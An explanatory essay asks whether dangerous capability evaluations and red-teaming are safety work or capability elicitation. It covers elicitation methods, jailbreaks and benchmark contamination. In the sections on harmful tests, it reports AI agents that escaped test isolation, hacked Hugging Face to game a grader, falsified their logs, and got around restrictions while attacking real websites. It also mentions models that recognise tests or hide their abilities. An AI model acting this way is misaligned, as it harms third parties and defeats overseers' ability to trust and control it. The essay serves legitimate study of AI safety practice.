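# Dangerous capability evaluations and red-teaming: safety work or capability elicitation?

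## What is tested, and why the label matters

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Red-teaming means attacking a model, or the safeguards around it, to find failures before others do. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do both. They publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and usually describe both practices as safety work.

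It is fair to call dangerous capability evaluations safety work, since a developer that never looks for a dangerous ability will have trouble guarding against it. But to learn how capable a model is, testers need capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get the model's best performance. A team that wants a better product does much the same thing. So a developer could enter the same staff time and computing power in its accounts as safety work or as capabilities research, which is work that makes models more able, whatever its stated purpose.

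*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, however impressive the capability is. A model can explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply the centrifuges, so the main obstacle remains for most people. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a capable model can remove most of the obstacles by itself.

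### Four activities that share a name

People in the field use "evals" and "red-teaming" loosely, for at least four activities. The simplest is testing what a model can do. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's test programme, Phuong (2024) described how the company gives its models capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles with a planted security hole, and checks whether the model can break in without help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an attempt by the frontier developers' industry body to standardise terms, calls the most demanding version of this test a maximal capability evaluation. Testers run it before the developer adds safeguards, and they may use every tool they have, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because they want to find the upper limit of what the model can do. They are still supposed to have a particular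 attacker in mind, such as a thief who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much.

A high score does not show how much the model would help a real person. Uplift studies measure this with a controlled trial. Researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only web search, and assign both the same steps of a protocol, such as one for making a pathogen. If a share *p*₁ succeeds with the model and *p*₀ without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀.

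How much a model helps depends heavily on the task. In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are successes divided by failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the model group did.) But when 153 people did multi-stage work in a laboratory, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they finished. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but it does show a large gap between writing a protocol and completing an experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

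Red-teaming in the narrow sense means trying to get past a model's safeguards while they are switched on. A typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a problem does not make the risk low, especially if the team had little access or time. A successful attack doesn't reveal much about uplift either. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), most exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, and few compare that text with what a motivated person could have found through an ordinary search.

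Other tests examine how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, a tester might let an AI agent learn, halfway through a task, that its operators are about to shut it down, leave it a way to prevent this, and record what it does. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) call such tests alignment evaluations and expect them to be the hardest kind to build. They point out that a model's statement that it does not object to shutdown is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to avoid one. Good evidence is even harder to get when a model can recognise a test. When Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models), examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could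 not be reliable evidence of alignment.

In practice the four overlap. Phuong described her team's attempts to raise capability scores as a kind of red-teaming exercise, though the team wasn't attacking any safeguard. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, models found a way out of their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had set out to measure what its models could do, but it also learned something about what they tend to do.

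Attacking a safeguard reveals weaknesses that developers can fix, so it protects about as directly as testing can. Most of the dispute over the safety label concerns capability tests, which measure what a model can do. In running them, testers may also learn how to raise the model's score.

### From war games to safety frameworks

Red-teaming is much older than dangerous capability evaluation. In military war games, a red team plays the enemy so that planners can find weaknesses in a plan before a real opponent does. Computer security borrowed the term for people hired to break into a client's systems and then explain how they did it. Red teams in both fields test something whose purpose is known, but a general-purpose AI model can acquire abilities in training that its developer neither intended nor noticed.

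Shevlane and 20 colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits based their 2023 proposal on that problem. They were concerned with extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities worth testing for, from hacking and weapons acquisition to deception and the ability to build new AI systems. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own. Test results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard it.

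The same paper also raises the main objection to the practice, so doubts about whether this is purely safety work date from the original proposal. It warns that testing could itself spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development through published results, test questions that others could train on, elicitation techniques, and models that researchers deliberately made dangerous in order to study them.

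ARC Evals, a non-profit team, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for self-proliferation, the ability of a model to copy itself and pay its own running costs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad programme at a developer, testing the company's Gemini models for hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation and what they called self-reasoning. One self-reasoning task asked the model to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked all swear words, so the model could succeed only by noticing the monitor and disabling it. That summer, Phuong said that the link between the tests and real threats was rough, and that none of the tests was hard enough that a model passing it would justify drastic action.

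Safety frameworks define what counts as "hard enough". A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its main component is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger mitigations. A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure that lowers a risk found in testing, such as a misuse filter, tighter security, restricted access or a delayed release. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023, and sixteen developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes twelve frameworks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm reaches the "High" level and needs security controls and safeguards. A model that could open unprecedented new routes reaches the "Critical" level,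 and OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a matching standard.

Developers do not run every test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough order, from cheap to expensive:

- Compare the new model with an older one already judged safe, using benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score). If the new model is consistently weaker on biology, say, the developer can usually stop there.
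- If it is not weaker, ask whether it removes a bottleneck. Experts might think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, in which case the test is whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work.
- If no bottleneck is left to point to, simulate a long stretch of the attack itself, with and without the model, and measure how much more often people succeed.

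Real assessments are messier, and developers often run several of these at once. But the order explains why "evaluation" can mean an automated run of a few hours or a long trial with human volunteers, and why it is hard to tell from a developer's total evaluation spending which kind it paid for.

By 2026 capability evaluations are almost ubiquitous, though their rigour varies greatly, according to Casper and colleagues. The results have changed since Phuong's talk, and several developers now report that their tests can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Governments have begun to write testing into their rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, includes evaluations for the most advanced models. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory testing protocols and evaluation gates before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI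 asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

### Why anyone counts safety spending

Outsiders see little of what happens inside a frontier developer, and few could judge the quality of its safety research. It is easier to compare developers by their safety share, the percentage of staff, computing or money that counts as safety work. People read this share as a sign of how seriously a company takes the risks it talks about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the allocation of compute as one of three figures the public could follow, and the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week in July 2026. Outsiders' counts of safety work already include tests too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' published research,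 treats safety evaluations as a category of safety research and lists nine papers in it.

So far, the label mostly affects reputation. Under several proposals from late 2026, it would also affect compliance with rules. For example, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests a minimum safety share of 25%, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a 15% cap on capabilities research to estimate how far AI development could slow.

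Suppose that of every 100 chip-hours of research, a developer uses 4 for undisputed safety research and another 4 for dangerous capability evaluations. Its safety share is 8% if the evaluations count as safety research and 4% if they do not, but its models are equally safe either way. If the developer had to meet a minimum safety share, a broad definition of safety research would let it meet part of that quota with tests it would have run anyway. If its capabilities research were capped, the same definition would give it a reason to relabel elicitation as evaluation. But if a strict definition counted every dangerous capability evaluation toward the cap, the easiest response would be to test less.

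Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds the same difficulty using an economic model. In the model, a developer divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, except when safety work also advances capability. Dangerous capability evaluations are an obvious candidate for that exception.

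Whether a test belongs in a developer's safety share therefore depends on three things that cannot be determined from its name. The first is whether testing adds capability, by teaching the developer how to get more out of the model or by giving it a target to train towards. The second is whether a worrying result changes what the developer builds, guards or releases. The third is who pays, because the safety share can include only what the developer itself pays for, and outside firms, non-profits and government institutes do much of the work, sometimes at their own expense.

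## How elicitation works and what it adds to a model

A test can show that a model has a capability but can hardly ever show that it lacks one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better software or more time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case from computer security. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in one benchmark. Buffer overflows are common programming errors that attackers use to take over software. Another team ran the same model with different agent software, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The model exploited 71% of the errors on the first attempt, and all of them when given several attempts.

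Anyone who had relied on the 5% would have badly underestimated the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers elicit more ability from the model than an attacker could. This is why safety teams work hard to raise a model's score on dangerous tasks.

### How testers raise a score

Testers usually start by preventing refusals, because a model that refuses to answer questions about weapons will fail a weapons test even if it could answer them correctly. A developer can turn off the filters around its model, as OpenAI does in its hacking tests, or use a version without refusal training. Outsiders can remove refusals from an open-weight model themselves, since anyone can download and alter its files.

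In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from models in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. One of their methods was to fine-tune a model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then multiplied each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. For example, a model with 70% accuracy scores 7% if it complies with 10% of requests. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90%, it scores 63%, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. In the study, the gap between the versions with and without safeguards grew with model size, presumably because larger models contain more knowledge.

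Further gains come from prompts, such as a few solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step, and from tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would give the same improvement as such additions. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an addition as a model trained with compute *C′* would without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

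Most of the techniques reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much compute to train. With a fivefold gain and a cost of 1%, a developer that had spent $50 million on training could spend another $500,000 and match the performance of a $250 million run on one kind of task.

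But these gains are narrower than those from more training, which tends to help with everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with sums. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into the models they sell, so an evaluator who adds them today should expect smaller gains.

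Letting the model try more than once also helps. If it succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 5%, the chance is about 64% in 20 tries and about 95% in 59.

In practice the benefit can be much smaller. An average success rate of 5% may mean that a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case more tries add nothing. A success is also of little use to someone who can't recognise it. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with twenty versions of a laboratory protocol, only one of which works, doesn't know which to follow.

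Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have measured how much this matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten long attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

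On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain relied on lenient scoring, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

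McFadyen and colleagues also let the models work for longer. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can read and write. Raising this cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though the researchers used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a cap more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. AISI had separately run ten models on hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens.

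AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts short the tasks that would worry a tester most. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester who never raises the cap will also underestimate how fast models are improving.

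A single long attempt is cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total cost grows because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling produced about the same improvement and the last few points cost the most.

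Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably it does so. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

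On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the model's performance. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. When the researchers had only weak demonstrations, but not very poor ones, and could grade the model's answers, they could still recover most of the performance with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better answers.

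Those models were small and did not resist. If a model's ability exceeds any human's, good demonstrations may not exist. *Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 paper, adds that a model might hide its abilities if it recognises that it is being trained to elicit them.

### Does elicitation reveal an ability or create one?

Someone who counts elicitation as safety work can argue that it adds nothing to the model, because the ability was already there and the testers only found it before somebody else did. Greenblatt and colleagues offer definitions that help test this claim. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is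 not.

Some fine-tuning clearly reveals abilities the model already had. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, and 51 compliant answers can't teach it biology. In the password experiment, the researchers also knew the ability was present because they had hidden it themselves. Nobody has that assurance with an ordinary model, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear whether fine-tuning has brought out an existing ability or taught it again. A very large fine-tuning run can teach new skills, which is ordinary training rather than elicitation.

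Many cases fall in between. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, they gave them information the models did not have, which accounts for some of the 25.2-point gain. Agent software with a built-in database of known security holes would be even closer to the dictionary. In such cases the test measures the combined ability of the model and its equipment. That is worth knowing if an attacker could put together the same equipment, but it is hard to say that the model had the ability all along.

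Elicitation can be useful to a product team even where the argument holds. Without the password, a locked coding model performed about as well as a model one-seventh its size. After a few demonstrations, it could write code almost as well as before the researchers locked it. It had gained no new knowledge, but its owner could do much more with it. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that deployed AI systems already used many of the techniques they had reviewed.

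What elicitation adds depends largely on whether the testers know something that the product team doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately chose simple, general methods, and a developer that already uses them would learn little about performance from watching a safety team apply them. A tester who spends months getting one model through one hacking benchmark is more likely to discover something new. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether testers have done so. AISI notes that evaluators do not even consistently report how large a budget they allowed.

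### What is left when the test is over

A finished test leaves behind more than a score, and some of it is useful to people who build products:

- Agent software is probably the easiest thing to reuse. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple program for mathematics, medicine and software engineering, and nothing about such a program limits it to dangerous tasks.
- Tuned models vary. Few legitimate customers need a model that will answer any question about pathogens, but many would pay for one that has become better at finding bugs.
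- Task sets let any team measure its progress, and developers can also train on them or on similar tasks.
- Transcripts record how the model went about each task. The successful ones can serve as demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues needed very few of those.
- Know-how is the hardest to confine. A tester who has learned how large a budget a model needs, or when it should abandon an attempt and start afresh, takes that knowledge along to the next team.

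Some evidence suggests that companies see commercial value in this material. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, the non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, read more than a thousand transcripts of the agents involved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts of the models' reasoning into the published report and withheld some figures, both to protect its intellectual property.

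Elicitation methods could also help attackers. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that Casper and colleagues updated in 2026, says rival companies and countries might gain from sharing some work on dangerous capabilities. For instance, a developer might warn others that a new system could help criminals. But the *Singapore Consensus* adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share".

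Hacking may be an especially awkward case. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on one benchmark of attack and one of defence. Extra spending often led to more successful attacks but didn't meaningfully improve defence. Two benchmarks can't establish a rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, what testers learn about spending more on a hacking test will help attackers more than defenders.

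### When the test itself does harm

In 2026 hacking tests went wrong at several organisations, most seriously at OpenAI.

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to METR, the company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some had impossible tasks because the weakness they were given did not allow a break-in. Many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat, and they found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software.

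Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to read their logs and reject any flag they had not earned. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

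Some agents also found a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another. METR saw this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. It still matters because testers rely on logs to tell whether a model has really solved a task.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the software service, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not know about the attack on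 Hugging Face while it was happening. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and announced its role on 21 July.

Some of what made this a good test of ability also made it dangerous. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its products from helping with hacking, and most of the activity came from an internal model that was unusually persistent. The company says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Testers have to turn off blocking filters to measure what the model can do, but they can keep a monitor running and stop the test when it raises an alarm.

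The purpose of the test is also unclear. OpenAI's report presents such evaluations as a way to choose safeguards before a release, yet it describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of METR's inquiry, attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company has good reason to find out what an internal model can do, especially if its own staff will use it. But safety testing and ordinary development were closely connected here. The same computing environment handled both training and evaluation, and agents had begun leaving one another messages during training runs in May.

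Outsiders can confirm only part of this story. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded its safeguards and its own investigation. METR therefore had direct evidence of how the agents in the transcripts behaved, but the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

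OpenAI says it is isolating its research systems more tightly, monitoring models' reasoning more widely, changing how it trains models and centralising its incident response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences and for details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

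Anthropic's models reached real systems for a more mundane reason. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

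The models had false information about where they were, but Anthropic's follow-up suggests that this does not fully explain their behaviour. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic nevertheless considers the misbehaviour narrow, because each incident involved a single copy of the model, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

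*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers further incidents on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these incidents, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

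Government testers have had trouble as well. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its routine hacking tests, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the incident. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices.

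Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

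The two sides also describe the testing differently. The complaint accuses OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models", while the company's technical report presents its evaluations as a way to make its models safer.

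## How danger tests become training targets and publicity

Even a danger test that goes as planned can give the developer benefits other than safety. If a program can grade the answers, engineers can use the test to train the next model to score higher. If the developer announces an alarming result, customers and investors learn how capable the model is.

### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company made it for its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to manage safety risks from its own models. The framework then had a risk category for autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of that category's "Medium" level. Developers soon made SWE-bench Verified scores a standard part of launch announcements, to show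 how well their models write software.

Academic researchers had published the original SWE-bench a year earlier. They collected resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code to fix the bug. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass. Others already passed and are run again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

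OpenAI suspected that this procedure underestimated models. One task was based on a report that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the model's code had to give a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. To find such cases, OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers and had three of them check each of 1,699 tasks. It discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks.

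GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, compared with 16% of the original set. Easy tasks made up a larger share of the new set, which explains part of the increase. But models also did better within each level of difficulty, which is what we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

This was careful safety work, because a test that understates a model's ability gives false reassurance, just as weak elicitation does. It also helped people building coding products. Repairing a Python library is not dangerous in itself, and customers pay for it. OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers published the tasks, difficulty ratings and improved grading software for anyone to use.

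The grading software matters because reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a program to grade attempts at them. SWE-bench has the program, and its method for creating tasks works on almost any public project with a record of past repairs, so a developer can train for the test without using the 500 test tasks. Academic groups have openly built collections of similar tasks for training, including SWE-Gym (2024) and SWE-smith (2025), the second from a team that included some of SWE-bench's creators. The leading developers disclose little about their own training tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many resemble published danger tests.

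OpenAI later built two tests of how well AI agents can do AI research. MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. Software scores the agent's entry and compares it with the human results. In PaperBench, from April 2025, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and a language model grades the work against a detailed checklist. Both are motivated by the worry that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can supervise it. But an AI company would also want to use an agent that does well on them for its own research, and training towards either test would plainly be capabilities research.

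OpenAI acknowledges that test scores influence what it works on, and warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that a flawed evaluation can distort both its safety decisions and its research priorities. According to Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a summary of a podcast with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, the two would like new coding evaluations to measure "design taste", among other things, within the Preparedness Framework. Customers care about design taste, but it is hard to think of a severe harm that depends on it.

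### Why developers moved on

By early 2026 progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very able programmer. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description did not mention.

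The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, trying different prompts over 15 turns: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Gemini recited parts of one task and its fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required and that a later version of the software had introduced.

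None of this proves that anyone deliberately trained on the test. The tasks come from popular public code, which is likely to be in the training data of a model trained on the public internet. OpenAI had warned of this when it released the test. Still, rising scores had come to partly reflect how often the material appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

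They did not all stop. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* repeated its "striking" score of 93.9%. That score warrants some caution. If 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks are flawed, or about 82, a model that solved every task except those would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Mythos Preview must therefore have solved at least 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have memorized the fixes, or it may have been good at guessing what the hidden tests required, which would be a real but unusual skill.

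OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public tasks. Within eight months the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test as well, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks were too strict, like those in the older test, and others accepted incomplete repairs. OpenAI had found much less memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro, so a good part of the increase probably reflects better programming.

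It is hard to say how much these tests contributed to that improvement. Coding assistants are among the most profitable AI products, and developers would have worked on them without a danger test. OpenAI supplied a trusted benchmark, which makes it easier to see which changes to a model help. The benchmark has become much less useful for its original purpose, which was to warn a safety team when a model's autonomy has become dangerous. A test that models have partly memorised can trigger that warning too early, and impossible tasks can delay it.

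### Measuring the overlap

SWE-bench Verified is one case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many supposed safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They first needed a single number for how capable a model is. They collected models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, ranging from common sense to mathematics and medicine, in a table *B*, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the weights *w*ⱼ that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. The capability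 score of model *i* is its weighted total, Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ. Among 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For example, if there are five models and the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. The correlation ranges from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones.

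For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering difficult questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
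| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
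| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its score on these simply by training a bigger model, then report the gain as progress on safety. Tests of jailbreak resistance did not have this problem, which fits the view that attacking safeguards is the part of testing that best deserves to be called safety work.

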